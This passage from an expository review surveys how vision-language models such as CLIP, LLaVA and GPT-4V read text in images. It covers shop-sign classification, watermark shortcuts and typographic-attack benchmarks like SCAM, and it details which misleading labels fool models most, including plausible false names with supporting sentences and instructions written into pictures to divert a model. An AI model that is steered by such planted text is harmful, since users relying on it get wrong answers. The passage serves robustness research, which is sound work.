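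The measured gain could also understate what writing contributes, because the "image network alone" may already use text. *Multi-Modal Reasoning Graph for Scene-Text Based Fine-Grained Image Classification and Retrieval* (Mafla, Dey and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier experiment in which Movshovitz and colleagues trained an ordinary image network to classify shop fronts. The network learned to concentrate on the writing without being told to. This resembles CLIP's reading, and few people would object to reading in this task.

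Mafla and colleagues used the same two collections with a better image network, Google's text reader and a step that relates words to objects in the scene, adding one component at a time.

| Ingredients | Businesses | Drinks |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture and objects in it | 72.88% | 74.96% |
| The same, plus words | 82.51% | 77.46% |
| The same, plus positions of words and objects | 85.81% | 79.87% |

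They argue that position helps because a word at the top of a building often names the business, while the same word elsewhere may not. The gain is smaller for drinks because the bottle pictures are often of poor quality and their lettering is hard to read.

A word on an object is of little use to a classifier that doesn't know what sort of thing carries that word. Bai and colleagues' system correctly identified a photograph showing the words "cakes", "pastries" and "open" as a bakery. It put nearly all the weight on the first two words, although neither is the class name. The word "Starbucks" on another sign led it to choose "cafe". *Knowledge Mining with Scene Text for Fine-Grained Recognition* (2022) adds background knowledge about the words from sources such as Wikipedia, and reports better classification on both collections.

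Bai and colleagues' system mistook a dry cleaner's for a tobacco shop because its text reader picked up "cigarettes" and missed "laundromat". In another picture, it missed "root beer" on one can, read "ginger" and "ale", and answered "ginger ale". The dry cleaner's probably did sell cigarettes, but the word didn't describe the business. A classifier therefore has to work out which thing a word describes as well as what it means, and CLIP's single image vector has no obvious way to represent that.

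In both collections, the people who put up the writing mostly wanted to tell customers what they would be getting. The scores measure how useful text is when nearly all of it is sincere and nobody has added false words to the pictures.

### Reading in order to identify something

To tell people what an object is when they can't see it, helpers often have to read the writing on it. Blind people use the phone application VizWiz to photograph something, record a question and get answers from remote helpers. In *Vision Skills Needed to Answer Visual Questions*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2020) studied 22,204 VizWiz questions that had an answer. For each one, five paid workers saw the picture, the question and ten answers, and ticked every skill needed to answer it. By majority vote, 93.25% of the questions needed object recognition and 45.33% needed text recognition.

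An earlier study by Brady and colleagues sorted 1,000 such questions by what the person was asking for, with one category per question, and found that only 17% were requests to read something. Zeng and colleagues attribute the difference largely to method, since they also counted the steps on the way to an answer and allowed several skills per question. For example, someone who asks "What is this?" about a tin is asking about the object, but a helper may have to read the tin to answer. It is uncertain how many questions are like this, because the workers may have ticked boxes too readily.

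In *Say It My Way* (2026), a diary study of blind people using conversational assistants, 20.33% of the interactions included a question about text and 8.79% a question about what something was. Examples of the second kind include "What is in the boxes?" and a question about whether a Stonyfield product was yogurt. Answering "boxes" to the first would have been accurate but unhelpful, because both questions are about contents, which a photograph of the outside can reveal only through writing or a picture on the package.

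Models can misidentify packaged groceries when they fail to use the writing on them properly. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025) tested generative vision-language models, which write a response to an image and a question or instruction, on product photographs of the kind blind people might take. One model described a can of Great Value light red kidney beans as Honeysuckle Hill turkey chili. Two captions of a twelve-pack of Sprite Zero got "Zero" right but the brand wrong, calling it Dr Pepper Zero and Pepsi Zero Sugar. No model gave the correct fat content of a pack of ground beef, even though the figure was clearly visible.

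More text in view can make a product harder to identify. In the same study, a text panel in the picture cut the odds of a correct identification by 43.5%, which would lower an even chance to about 36%. This is probably because the dense print on a package consists largely of ingredients, nutrition figures and instructions, which seldom name the product.

CLIP-type models have trouble with packages too. Maminta and Atienza (2026), in *What Matters for Grocery Product Retrieval with Open Source Vision Language Models*, tested 190 of them on 409 grocery products. Each model had to match photographs to short descriptions of the products, which gave details such as colour, shape, brand and size. The best model ranked the right description first for 77.0% of the photographs and in its top five for 94.5%. OpenAI's CLIP, in a larger version than the one in the apple experiments, scored 56.8% and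 81.4%. The models usually ranked the right description near the top but confused similar products. Maminta and Atienza didn't test the models with the writing removed, so the figures don't show how much of the success came from reading. Raising the resolution of the best-suited models beyond a certain point didn't improve the results, which suggests that illegible small print wasn't the main obstacle.

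A system can also use a printed label without reading it. *PRISM* (2025) describes a system for shopping carts that first uses a CLIP-type model to pick the 35 most similar products from a catalogue, then cuts away the background and compares fine details of the photograph with those of each one's catalogue picture. Its developers added the last stage because products of the same type from different brands can look very similar. Such a comparison can treat the lettering as one more pattern, just as someone who doesn't know the alphabet could still match two identical cans.

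The latest models are better at finding things on a shelf. *Seeing Like a Shopper* (2026) showed models pictures of shelves on which each product had a letter, named a product and asked for its letter. Three models that run on their companies' servers (Qwen3.8-Flash, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna) each answered 72 questions on front views and got 93% to 94% right. They scored slightly lower, 85% to 92%, when the shelf appeared at an angle. Two small models that anyone can download scored 25% and 58% on the front views. They scored 88% and 82% on simplified drawings of packs with the product name printed on them, so they seem to have more trouble with real packaging than with letters. When the question described a need instead of naming a product, the three larger models chose a suitable product on 90% to 96% of the shelves they gave an answer for, against 8% for random guessing. The test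 with product photographs doesn't separate reading from recognising a familiar package, and shoppers do both.

### Stickers with the correct answer

CLIP's ability to read can look like a pure advantage when every label is correct. In *Pixels still beat text*, Fort wrote the ten CIFAR-10 class names on paper, cut out images of them and digitally pasted the correct name onto each of the 10,000 test pictures. CLIP had misclassified 1,263 of the pictures without these stickers, but with them it scored 100%. For example, it had mistaken one frog for a bird, and it classified the picture correctly once the "FROG" sticker was added.

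These stickers are better evidence than any writing on real objects, because Fort copied the words from the answer key. In the formula, the chance that a picture of a bird carries the word "frog" is zero, so the word outweighs any appearance. A program that read only the sticker would also have scored 100%. By comparison, the classifier that used only the words on real shop fronts scored 46.1%, even on pictures in which the text reader had found text. Fort's result therefore does not show how often the writing on real objects is correct.

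Writing the correct label on an object, such as "BIRD" on a picture of a bird, does not necessarily make the picture harder to misclassify. Fort made changes to the pixels, too small to notice, that were chosen to push CLIP towards some other class. They worked as easily on pictures with the correct sticker as on pictures without it. When he restricted the changes to the area of the sticker, they often failed, and CLIP could still read the word to some extent. The word was fairly hard to disturb on its own, but changes elsewhere in the picture could override both the word and the bird.

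Stickers with a wrong class name typically changed CLIP's answer to that name, as the apple example suggests. Fort doesn't consider this an adversarial attack in the traditional sense.

### Text that accompanies a class without naming it

Shop signs and bottle labels are there to name things. A lot of other writing in photographs, such as a photographer's copyright mark, a date stamp or a seller's web address, has a different purpose. It may still appear more often with some classes than with others, and a classifier can learn to use it.

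The best-known case is ImageNet's "carton" category (cardboard boxes). Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found that many of its training pictures have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, but none of the pictures in its validation set, which researchers use for testing, have one. The standard network ResNet-50 correctly classified only 48% of the validation cartons, compared with 76% of all validation pictures. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) reports that an older network, VGG16, also relies on the watermark, and that carton pictures often have a web domain or a time stamp in the bottom right corner.

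Li and colleagues put a transparent watermark on every picture in the validation set, repeating the Chinese word for "shortcut" three times. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. The average probability it gave to "carton" across all the pictures rose from 0.07% to about 7.6%, and its accuracy on actual cartons rose by 40 percentage points.

The watermark affected CLIP too, but less. The three versions that Li and colleagues tested lost between 3.6 and 4.9 points overall and gained 12 to 16 points on cartons. The probability of "carton" on pictures of other things changed by at most 0.03 points. So the watermark mainly helped CLIP with boxes that it was already close to classifying correctly. Li and colleagues found similar watermarks on carton pictures in LAION, the source of the training data for two of these versions, which could explain the effect.

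According to Li and colleagues, the original watermarks gave the names of carton factories or of people to contact there. Someone who reads Chinese could fairly take a carton factory's name across a picture as evidence that the picture shows a carton. The supplement to the published paper, *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023), tests whether ResNet-50 reached its answer that way by varying the words in the watermark and measuring the network again.

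| Watermark | Change in accuracy on all pictures (points) | Change in accuracy on cartons (points) |
|---|---|---|
| "shortcut" three times, Chinese | −26.64 | +40 |
| "one two three four five six", Chinese | −6.12 | +22 |
| "shortcut" twice, Korean | −12.30 | +34 |
| "shortcut", Japanese | −2.66 | +18 |
| "shortcut", English | −6.39 | +8 |
| "abcdefghijkl" | −5.54 | +4 |
| "shortcut", Arabic | −7.79 | +4 |

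None of these texts mentions a carton, but all of them made "carton" more likely for pictures of cartons. The supplement concludes that the presence of the watermark matters and its content doesn't. This is true of the words' meaning, but the shapes of the characters clearly matter a great deal, since the gain on cartons ranges from 4 to 40 points. The supplement notes that the effect is strongest for complex characters that resemble the original watermarks. The network lost 5 to 6 points overall with the Latin letters, which hardly favoured cartons, so part of that loss must have another cause, perhaps that the letters cover the middle of the picture.

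By Bayes' rule, writing that appears more often on pictures of one class than another is evidence for that class, whatever the writing means. This is true of a watermark like this as well as the word on a shampoo bottle, and relying on the watermark is statistically sound within ImageNet's training pictures. The difference appears when someone changes the words. If a factory prints "conditioner" in place of "shampoo", the text becomes evidence for conditioner, and a classifier that uses the word properly will change its answer. A network that merely reacts to dense white characters should give the same answer if one factory's name is replaced by another's, or by the word "shortcut". A watermark also remains useful evidence only as long as pictures of cartons keep coming from the same sellers. A printed product name is useful in a new shop and in a new photograph, because manufacturers everywhere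 have the same reason to print it.

A network can quickly learn to rely on text that is poor evidence of what a picture shows. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) describes an experiment with pictures of two classes of birds, each with its usual background, either land or water. A semi-transparent mark reading "© PHOTOSTOCK", which has nothing to do with the kind of bird, appeared mostly on pictures of one class. After 20 rounds of training on these pictures, ResNet-50 got 98.9% right on new pictures with the same pattern and 66.5% on the least favourable combination of bird, background and mark. The background had more influence than the mark, but the network used both.

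Categories other than carton also respond to text. In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) put random, meaningless strings of seven characters (Chinese, Latin, Hindi or digits) on 998 pictures and checked how the outputs of 20 networks changed. For each ImageNet category, they computed how reliably its score alone distinguished pictures with a string from the same pictures without one. Chinese characters had by far the strongest effect, and the affected categories included "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe". In one network, GoogLeNet, up to 285 of the 1,000 categories were sensitive to Chinese characters.

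The categories that reacted most to Latin letters, Hindi characters and digits were of a different kind, such as "web site" and "book jacket". Bykov and colleagues consider the reaction to Chinese characters undesirable but don't say the same of these reactions. The distinction is sensible, because most book jackets have writing on them, so letters are part of what a book jacket looks like. Brooms are connected with Chinese characters only because some online sellers put their names on the photographs.

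## What tests with misleading labels count as correct, and what they find

Most of the writing on shop fronts and bottles is true. Researchers study typographic attacks with pictures in which the added writing is always false, and count how often a model gives that writing as its answer. The count depends on which words they add, which answers they allow and which answer they mark as correct.

### Who chooses the word and who decides the answer

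Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, present what they describe as the largest and most varied collection of real photographs of objects with misleading labels. Nine people with nine different smartphones took 1,162 photographs of objects in homes, shops and streets. Beside each object they placed a sticky note with an unrelated English word written by hand, such as "taxi" next to a clock. Volunteers recorded the name of each object and the attack word, meaning the misleading word on the note. The collection has 660 object names and 206 attack words, which include "knife", "lion" and phrases that matter for self-driving cars, such as "no left turn".

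The test counts the volunteers' names for the objects as correct. The model chooses between the object's name and the attack word. CLIP-type models compare the photograph with captions built from each. Generative vision-language models must answer the question "What entity is depicted in the image?" with (a) or (b). In the journal version, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2026) add that they randomly varied which letter stood for the object, in case a model favoured one letter.

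They also made two altered copies of every photograph. In one, they painted over the writing in the note's colour, leaving the note blank. In the other, they digitally replaced the writing with the same word in a standard font. A model's score on the blank-note copies shows whether it can recognise the objects at all.

*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) includes a test called ImageNet-T, built from the 50,000 pictures in ImageNet's validation set. For each picture, a program picks one of the 999 wrong class names at random and draws it on the picture in eight places. For example, a bald eagle got "boathouse" and a roll of toilet paper got "mortarboard". The model chooses among all 1,000 class names, and only the picture's original ImageNet category counts as correct.

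Qraitem, Tasnim and colleagues (2024), in *Vision-LLMs Can Fool Themselves with Self-Generated Typographic Attacks*, built a test for generative models from five existing collections of photographs, which cover pet breeds, car models, flowers, aircraft and dishes. They compared several ways of choosing the false text. The simplest was to pick a random wrong category from the same collection, and another was to pick the wrong category that a model rated most similar to the right one. They also had models invent a wrong name and a sentence to make it more believable. In one example, a picture of an old-looking Volkswagen carried the name Audi and the claim that the company was "re-imagining an old design for a modern era".

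Qraitem and colleagues put the text on white strips above and below the picture, because text drawn on the picture could cover something important, such as a car's logo. The model then picks from a shuffled list of the right name and the wrong names that the different methods produced for that picture.

| Test | How the attack word is chosen | Where it appears | Answers on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
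| SCAM | The makers pick an unrelated word | Handwritten on a note beside the object | Two |
| ImageNet-T | At random from the wrong class names | Drawn on the picture in eight places | 1,000 |
| Qraitem and colleagues | At random, by similarity, or with a supporting sentence | White strips above and below | The right name and several wrong ones |

By design, none of these tests includes a truthful label, such as a note reading "clock" beside a clock, so being unable to read does not lower a model's score. On SCAM, a program could get every answer right without looking at the object, by reading the note and choosing the other answer. This is the reverse of Fort's CIFAR-10 experiment.

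Adding truthful notes would detect a program that always rejects what it reads, but not one that ignores writing, unless some of the objects, like the shampoo and conditioner bottles, could be told apart only by their labels. Some newer tests avoid this problem by asking about both the scene and the writing in the same picture, so a model must read the writing to answer one question and not be misled by it when answering the other.

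### Pictures with more than one true answer

Since before typographic attacks, ImageNet's answer key has given each picture a single category, although many pictures show several things. A photograph of a desk with a monitor on it may have "desk" as its only correct answer, so a model that answers "monitor" gets no credit even though the photograph shows one.

A picture can fit more than one class name, so the "wrong" word in a test of misleading labels might be true, which could distort the results. This rarely matters in ImageNet-T. Even if every picture fitted exactly one other class name, the chance of drawing that name would be 1 in 999, so only about 50 of the 50,000 pictures would carry a true word.

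The risk is greater when researchers choose attack words that suit the picture. In *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting*, Wang, Zhao and Larson (2025) used CLIP's similarity score to measure how well each of 579 one-word ImageNet class names matched each picture. For a picture of a baseball, this method picked "ballplayer", and photographs of baseballs often include players. For a dragonfly, it picked "lycaenid", a kind of butterfly, which is close but plainly false.

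The test used only pictures that the model got right without the text, and counted an attack as successful if the model's top answer then changed from the one in ImageNet's key. Suppose a model gives "desk" 45% and "monitor" 40% for a picture of a desk with a monitor. If someone writes "monitor" on the picture and the two swap places, the test records a successful attack, although both answers are true of the picture. The success rate doesn't show how many cases are like this.

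SCAM mostly avoids the problem, because its makers chose unrelated words and offer only two answers. Some cases may remain, because the attack words include "table", "wall", "floor" and "shadow", which could easily be in the background of a photograph of something else, and "green" and "wet", which aren't names of things. If a lamp stands on a table beside a note reading "table", both answers to "What entity is depicted in the image?" are arguably true. Such pairs can only be a small part of a collection in which "knife", "truck", "slow" and "lion" are the most frequent words.

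Accepting the name of every object in the picture would not help those who defend "iPod" as an answer for the apple. "Taxi" would still be wrong for the clock, because there is no taxi. To count such answers as correct, the test would also have to accept any name written in the picture, and then both of SCAM's answer choices would be correct and every model would score 100%.

### How often CLIP-type models follow the word

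The words in ImageNet-T are random, unlike the attack words Goh and colleagues selected. The results also cover ordinary image networks trained on ImageNet's categories without captions, which makes it possible to separate the effect of reading a word from that of covering part of the picture.

| Model | Accuracy on the original pictures | Accuracy with the wrong name added | Answered with the added name |
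|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 76.13% | 68.66% | 0.03% |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 59.85% | 22.61% | 40.42% |
| Ordinary ViT-B/32 | 78.73% | 75.03% | 0.02% |
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 63.40% | 45.06% | 13.07% |
| CLIP, ResNet-50x4 | 66.28% | 27.14% | 44.21% |
| CLIP, ResNet-50x16 | 70.67% | 27.99% | 50.22% |

The ordinary ResNet-50 lost about 7 points of accuracy although it almost never chose the added name, so drawing on a picture lowers accuracy somewhat by itself. The CLIP version of the same network lost 37 points and chose the added name for two in five pictures.

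Some of CLIP's errors match neither the object nor the added name. The ViT-B/32 version lost 18 points of accuracy but gave the added name for only 13% of the pictures, so at least 5 points of the loss come from pictures it assigned to some third category. Calling all 18 points "typographic" errors would overstate how often the model answered with the added name.

In a smaller test in the same paper, Wang, Jia and colleagues drew a wrong class name in four places on each tiny CIFAR-10 picture, which covered too much of it. CLIP's ResNet-50 answered with the written name 99.4% of the time, but the ordinary ResNet-50 got only 13.9% of these pictures right, close to the 10% expected from guessing. With so little of the object visible, the word is some of the best evidence left. Many of the pictures were still recognizable, though, since the ordinary ViT-B/32 got 65% right, while CLIP's version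 of that network got 17%.

Wang, Jia and colleagues also used a program to search for better prompts by adding words to the captions and keeping those that improved classification. The optimised prompts made little difference on ImageNet-T. With ResNet-50, the share of pictures classified under the added name rose from 40% to 45%. This counts against the idea that clumsy captions are the main cause, although the program selected prompts for general classification, not for telling the object from the writing.

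Westerhoff and colleagues tested 99 CLIP-type models on SCAM. On average, the handwritten notes lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points and the digital words by 36. Most models classified at least 97% of the images correctly when the notes were blank, so they could recognise the objects. As with the apple, a longer list of captions wouldn't have put the object's name ahead of the attack word.

OpenAI's original models did worst. With the writing visible, most of them scored between 32% and 40%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. The table compares a few of the other models, all with image encoders of similar size.

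| Model and training data | Blank note | Handwritten word | Digital word |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 97.59% | 39.71% | 20.24% |
| OpenCLIP, ViT-B/16, LAION-2B | 98.71% | 69.16% | 52.28% |
| OpenCLIP, ViT-B/16, CommonPool filtered with OpenAI's CLIP | 98.54% | 71.15% | 62.53% |
| OpenCLIP, ViT-B/16, CommonPool unfiltered | 98.02% | 88.72% | 81.65% |
| SigLIP, ViT-B/16 | 99.22% | 81.40% | 75.45% |
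| OpenCLIP, ViT-B/32, medium CommonPool | 88.11% | 89.84% | 90.70% |
| OpenCLIP, ViT-B/32, small CommonPool | 74.68% | 74.25% | 73.99% |

CommonPool is a large public pool of captioned web pictures. The models trained on its filtered and unfiltered versions make a fairly clean comparison, because they have the same design and, judging by their OpenCLIP names, processed the same number of examples, about a billion. The filter works like the one used for LAION-2B, and the model trained on the filtered pairs scored 17.6 points lower on the handwritten notes. This suggests that such a filter passes CLIP's tendency to follow written words on to the next model. Filters that instead kept pairs related to ImageNet's categories produced the most resistant models of this design, which scored 91% to 92%.

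The comparison with LAION-2B is harder to interpret because the model trained on it processed about 34 billion examples, and longer training may itself increase the effect. In *Emergence of Text Readability in Vision Language Models*, Park, Chun and colleagues (2025) found that the ability to read text in pictures appears abruptly and late in training, whereas understanding of what pictures show develops gradually from the start.

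Their finding probably also explains the last two rows of the table. Of the 99 models, 13 had processed only about 13 million or 128 million examples. The attack word, handwritten or digital, changed the accuracy of each by less than three points, presumably because they hadn't yet learned to read. Without these models, the average drop would be about 30 points instead of 26.

One of the 13 got 91.3% right with the handwritten words visible, slightly more than the 91.1% scored by Claude Sonnet 4, a far more capable generative model. A model can therefore score high on SCAM because it has good judgement or because it cannot read the words, and only a separate reading test could distinguish the two.

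Other results suggest that more legible notes mislead models more. Accuracy fell as the notes took up more of the photograph, and it was generally lower for image encoders that cut the picture into smaller squares, which may preserve the shapes of letters better. The number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) made no noticeable difference among CLIP-type models.

### Handwriting and digital text

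Photographing hundreds of notes is slow, so most researchers add the words by computer. Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that this is a reasonable substitute. Their data allow a picture-by-picture comparison of the two methods, averaged over the models in each group. The CLIP-type group here includes only models that scored above 90% with blank notes.

| Result, average number of photographs | CLIP-type models | Generative models |
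|---|---|---|
| Neither version misled the model | 648 | 741 |
| Only the digital word misled it | 154 | 96 |
| Only the handwritten word misled it | 18 | 124 |
| Both misled it | 341 | 201 |

The outcome was the same for both versions on 85% of the photographs with CLIP-type models and on 81% with generative ones. The digital word misled CLIP-type models more often than the handwritten one (495 photographs against 359), probably because a clean font is easier to read than hurried handwriting, so Westerhoff and colleagues' description of the two as "just as effective" is somewhat too generous for these models. For generative models, the totals are close (297 and 325), but the two versions often misled them on different photographs. Digital text is good enough for estimating how often a model errs, but it does not reliably predict which photographs the model will get wrong.

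### Generative models and the size of their language model

A generative vision-language model has an image encoder, often taken from a CLIP-type model, and a language model that receives the encoder's output and the question. Across the 12 generative models that Westerhoff and colleagues tested, the handwritten word lowered accuracy by about 27 points on average, nearly the same as for CLIP-type models, but the drop varied widely between models. In the model names below, 7B means that the language model has about seven billion parameters.

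| Model | Blank note | Handwritten word |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6, 7B | 97.50% | 58.43% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13B | 98.88% | 58.00% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 98.97% | 84.85% |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 97.24% | 58.05% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 99.14% | 52.02% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 97.42% | 81.67% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90B | 98.88% | 71.01% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.23% | 88.12% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.40% | 84.68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.31% | 91.13% |
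| GPT-4o | 99.48% | 96.82% |

Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that a larger language model makes a generative model less susceptible to misleading labels. The largest LLaVA and Gemma models score far higher than the smaller ones, but the trend isn't smooth. The 13B LLaVA is no better than the 7B one, the 12B Gemma is worse than the 4B one, and the 90B Llama scores lower than the 34B LLaVA. The 34B LLaVA also uses a different language model (Yi) from the 13B one (Vicuna), so part of its improvement may not come from size. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of their models, so the bottom rows provide little evidence about the effect of size.

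All the LLaVA models use the same image encoder, a version of OpenAI's CLIP that gets only 33.85% on SCAM when it chooses between two captions by itself. The 34B LLaVA gets 84.85% with that encoder, so the encoder's output must contain the information that the object is a clock as well as the information that the word on the note is "taxi". Shah had suspected the same about the apple. However, LLaVA's language model receives a separate vector for each small square of the picture, while CLIP condenses the whole picture into one vector, and some of the information may get lost in that step.

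Westerhoff and colleagues also tried giving a small LLaVA a more resistant image encoder. By itself, the new encoder scored 74.76% on SCAM, against 33.85% for the original encoder. But LLaVA with the new encoder was less accurate than the original LLaVA when the attack words were visible (45.48% against 54.69%), and worse at recognising objects beside blank notes. They tried only one small language model and didn't tune the training, so a more careful attempt might succeed. The result suggests that how the language model uses the encoder's output matters as much as the encoder.

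Evidence is mixed on whether models that read better are misled more or less often. The larger LLaVA models score higher on tests of reading text in pictures, and Westerhoff and colleagues take this as a sign that reading skill and resistance to misleading text improve together. They acknowledge that Kimura and colleagues found that models that read better were more susceptible. However, Kimura and colleagues tested instructions written into a picture to divert the model from its task, which a model can obey only if it reads them correctly.

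The two findings are compatible if reading helps an attack only up to a point. A model that can't read text can't be misled by it. MiniGPT-4, which Qraitem and colleagues describe as poor at reading text in pictures, lost only about 5 points to the most effective attack in their test, although it scored only 27.7% without any text. A model that can read but judges badly is the easiest to mislead, and one that does both well resists. LLaVA's scores suggest that resisting takes more than reading skill. The 34B version scored only 2.4 points higher than the 13B version on one common reading test (69.3% against 66.9%), but 27 points higher on SCAM.

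### Whether models weigh text as a sensible reader would

By the Bayesian standard, a sensible reader weights a label by how reliable its source is. CLIP changes its answer whenever the text shifts the odds toward the label by more than the object's lead over it, as in the apple example.

This arithmetic alone explains some findings that look like good judgement. Wang, Zhao and Larson found that pictures CLIP had classified with high confidence were harder to attack, and that attack words succeeded more often if they were similar to the picture. When each of 579 pictures had to get a different word, choosing the words by similarity rather than at random raised the success rate by 21%. The words chosen by similarity also lowered the accuracy of InstructBLIP, a generative model, from 63% to 39%, while random words lowered it from 62% to 49%.

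A sensible reader would also be easier to persuade that a dragonfly is another winged insect than that it is a truck. But CLIP's measure of similarity isn't always sensible. For a picture of a pizza, the method picked the label "sidewinder", a snake, and CLIP changed its answer to match. Wang, Zhao and Larson call this a glitch in how CLIP arranges meanings, and it's hard to see how any reader could find the label believable.

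The results of Qraitem and colleagues show a clearer difference between models. These are average accuracies over their five collections.

| Model | No text | Random wrong name | Similar wrong name, picked by CLIP | Wrong name and supporting sentence by GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 72.7% | 66.0% | 38.9% | 31.8% |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 50.8% | 27.3% | 18.3% | 9.9% |
| InstructBLIP | 60.2% | 26.8% | 20.6% | 14.9% |
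| MiniGPT-4 | 27.7% | 25.6% | 25.7% | 22.4% |

GPT-4V, which OpenAI released in 2023, lost 7 points of accuracy when a random wrong name was added to the picture, and 41 when the wrong name was plausible and came with a supporting sentence. LLaVA and InstructBLIP lost about half of their accuracy to a random name. When Qraitem and colleagues replaced the supporting sentence with one written for a different picture, the name and sentence together affected GPT-4V hardly more than the name alone, but they misled the other models more often than the name alone did. GPT-4V seems to have taken into account whether the text fitted the picture.

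GPT-4V's large losses are also partly excusable. The categories in these collections are narrow, so an object's appearance identifies it less clearly than in SCAM, and a caption above a photograph is normally true. GPT-4V recognised only 44.6% of the aircraft without text, and a person who can't tell one airliner from another would reasonably trust the caption too. The most effective attack removed 80% of its accuracy on aircraft, compared with 46% on cars and 41% on dishes, both of which it recognised over 80% of the time without text. Poor recognition can't be the whole explanation, though, because GPT-4V recognised 80.5% of the pet breeds without text and still lost 64% of that accuracy.

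The same excuse doesn't apply to SCAM. Nearly all the models can tell the object from the attack word when the note is blank, so the object's appearance should settle the question, and a note reading "taxi" should barely change the odds. Yet the accuracy of the smaller LLaVA and Gemma models fell below 60% when the attack word was on the note. Larger notes also misled CLIP-type models more often, even though the size of a legible note has no bearing on whether its word is accurate.

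These tests can't show whether models give less weight to a loose note than to printed packaging. The digital words in SCAM look typed, but they are on a sticky note, so their effect is little evidence of how much weight a model gives to print. Westerhoff and colleagues chose sticky notes partly because people use them to label things in offices, classrooms and shops, and those labels are mostly sincere. But the notes in SCAM lie beside the objects, so a reader has less reason to take them as labels than if they were stuck on.

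A direct test would show each model the same object with the same false word, once on a loose note and once printed on the package. SCAM may already contain part of this test, since its objects include shampoo, sunscreen, mosquito spray and dish soap, which usually come in packages with the name printed on them. In those photographs the manufacturer's label and the handwritten note presumably disagree. If a model weighs the two sources sensibly, the note should mislead it less often there than beside an object with no writing of its own, at least when both objects are equally easy to recognise by sight. The overall averages combine the two kinds of photograph, so they don't show whether this happens.

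Text also has too much influence when it reaches a model by other routes. In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested ten vision-language models on four tasks that mainly require looking at a picture, and varied the text. When text and picture disagreed, the models relied disproportionately on the text, a tendency they call "blind faith in text". The experiments seem to have supplied the text alongside the picture instead of writing it on an object, so part of the problem may be how these models treat words of any kind.

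### Word meaning or letter shapes

All of this assumes that a model responds to what the word means. But in SCAM and ImageNet-T, the word on the picture is also one of the possible answers, spelled the same way, so a model could in principle match the letters' shapes to the caption without using the word's meaning.

Wang and Ma (2025), in *Textural or Textual*, used pairs of words to try to separate the meaning of text from the shapes of its letters. Some pairs were synonyms, which mean the same but look different, and others were paronyms, which look alike but differ in meaning. An image encoder processes a picture in a series of layers, and Wang and Ma examined the output of each. If a layer represents meaning, its outputs should be close together for synonyms and far apart for paronyms. If it represents the shapes of letters, the reverse should be true.

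Wang and Ma found signs of both competing in the early layers. In the later layers, the encoder got better at telling meanings apart, but mostly because it got better at telling spellings apart. Clear differences in meaning emerged only in the final block of layers. They conclude that these models build their representation of text largely from its visual texture, rather than working towards its meaning step by step.

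CLIP classifies an image by comparing the encoder's final output with the captions, so the finding is compatible with the evidence that CLIP's answers can follow meaning, such as the switch to "waste container" when Goh and colleagues added the word "trash". But the finding makes the comparison with a human reader less exact. Someone who reads "taxi" on a note understands the word and then decides whether to believe it. If the encoder only arrives at the meaning in its last few steps, it has little opportunity to check the word against the clock before producing its output, and any such check would have to happen in a language model further on. This would fit the large differences between LLaVA models that share an encoder, although Wang and Ma's experiment doesn't test this explanation.

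### The newest measurements

Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, tested 22 models on difficult pictures, including some with misleading words that were either physically present or added digitally. SigLIP2, a more recent relative of CLIP from Google, did best overall. Versions of CLIP that other researchers had trained to withstand tiny changes to pixels had an accuracy of 31.6% on photographs with physical false labels, which was worse than ordinary CLIP. Resistance to pixel changes evidently doesn't carry over to misleading labels.

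Jia and colleagues also made heat maps of the parts of a picture that influenced each model most. In CLIP's maps, the text dominated whether or not it was relevant. SigLIP2 and another model, BLIP2, focused less on the text when the object was clear and more when it was hard to make out, which is how a sensible person would use a label. The evidence for this is thin, though, because the maps were only inspected by eye, and they show where a model's output is sensitive, which isn't the same as how strongly the model treats a word as evidence of what the object is.

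Both papers appeared in 2026, but the models in them are older. The newest in SCAM are Llama 4 Scout and Claude Sonnet 4, both from spring 2025, and the audit by Jia and colleagues includes no generative model from 2026. *Seeing Like a Shopper* did include 2026 models, which scored well at finding products on shelves, but the packaging was unaltered, so their scores don't show how they would treat a false label.

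Newer models would probably do well on SCAM, where GPT-4o already got all but about 37 of the 1,162 photographs right, so we can learn little more about the best models from it. A more informative test for them would use plausible labels on objects that are hard to identify, like the aircraft in the test by Qraitem and colleagues, where such labels cut GPT-4V's accuracy to 8.9%. It is also much less obvious that a model should ignore the text in such pictures.

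## How prompts and instructions change the right answer

Whether a model should use the writing in a picture depends on the question it is asked. Most tests with misleading labels ask one question about many pictures. Asking several questions about one picture shows how much the right answer changes with the question.

| Question about the labelled apple | Right answer | Is "iPod" right? |
|---|---|---|
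| What fruit is this? | An apple, or a Granny Smith | No |
| What does the note say? | "iPod" | Yes |
| What is this? | An apple, an apple with a note on it, perhaps a joke | No |
| Which caption fits? | Depends on the captions and on the meaning of "fits" | Perhaps |

Nearly everyone would give the same answers to "What fruit is this?" and "What does the note say?". "What is this?" is ambiguous, because "this" could mean the fruit, the note or the whole arrangement, and the asker hasn't specified how much detail they want. People can resolve the ambiguity by pointing or asking a question back, but a classifier with a fixed list of labels can do neither. Even so, "an iPod" would be wrong, because there is no iPod in the photograph. "Which caption fits?" is the only one of the four questions that could make "iPod" correct without asking about the writing, and only if "fits" means "would probably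 have appeared beside this picture" rather than "is true of it".

SCAM asks generative models "What entity is depicted in the image?" This is somewhat narrower than "What is this?", and it rules out the word on the note as an answer for the same reason.

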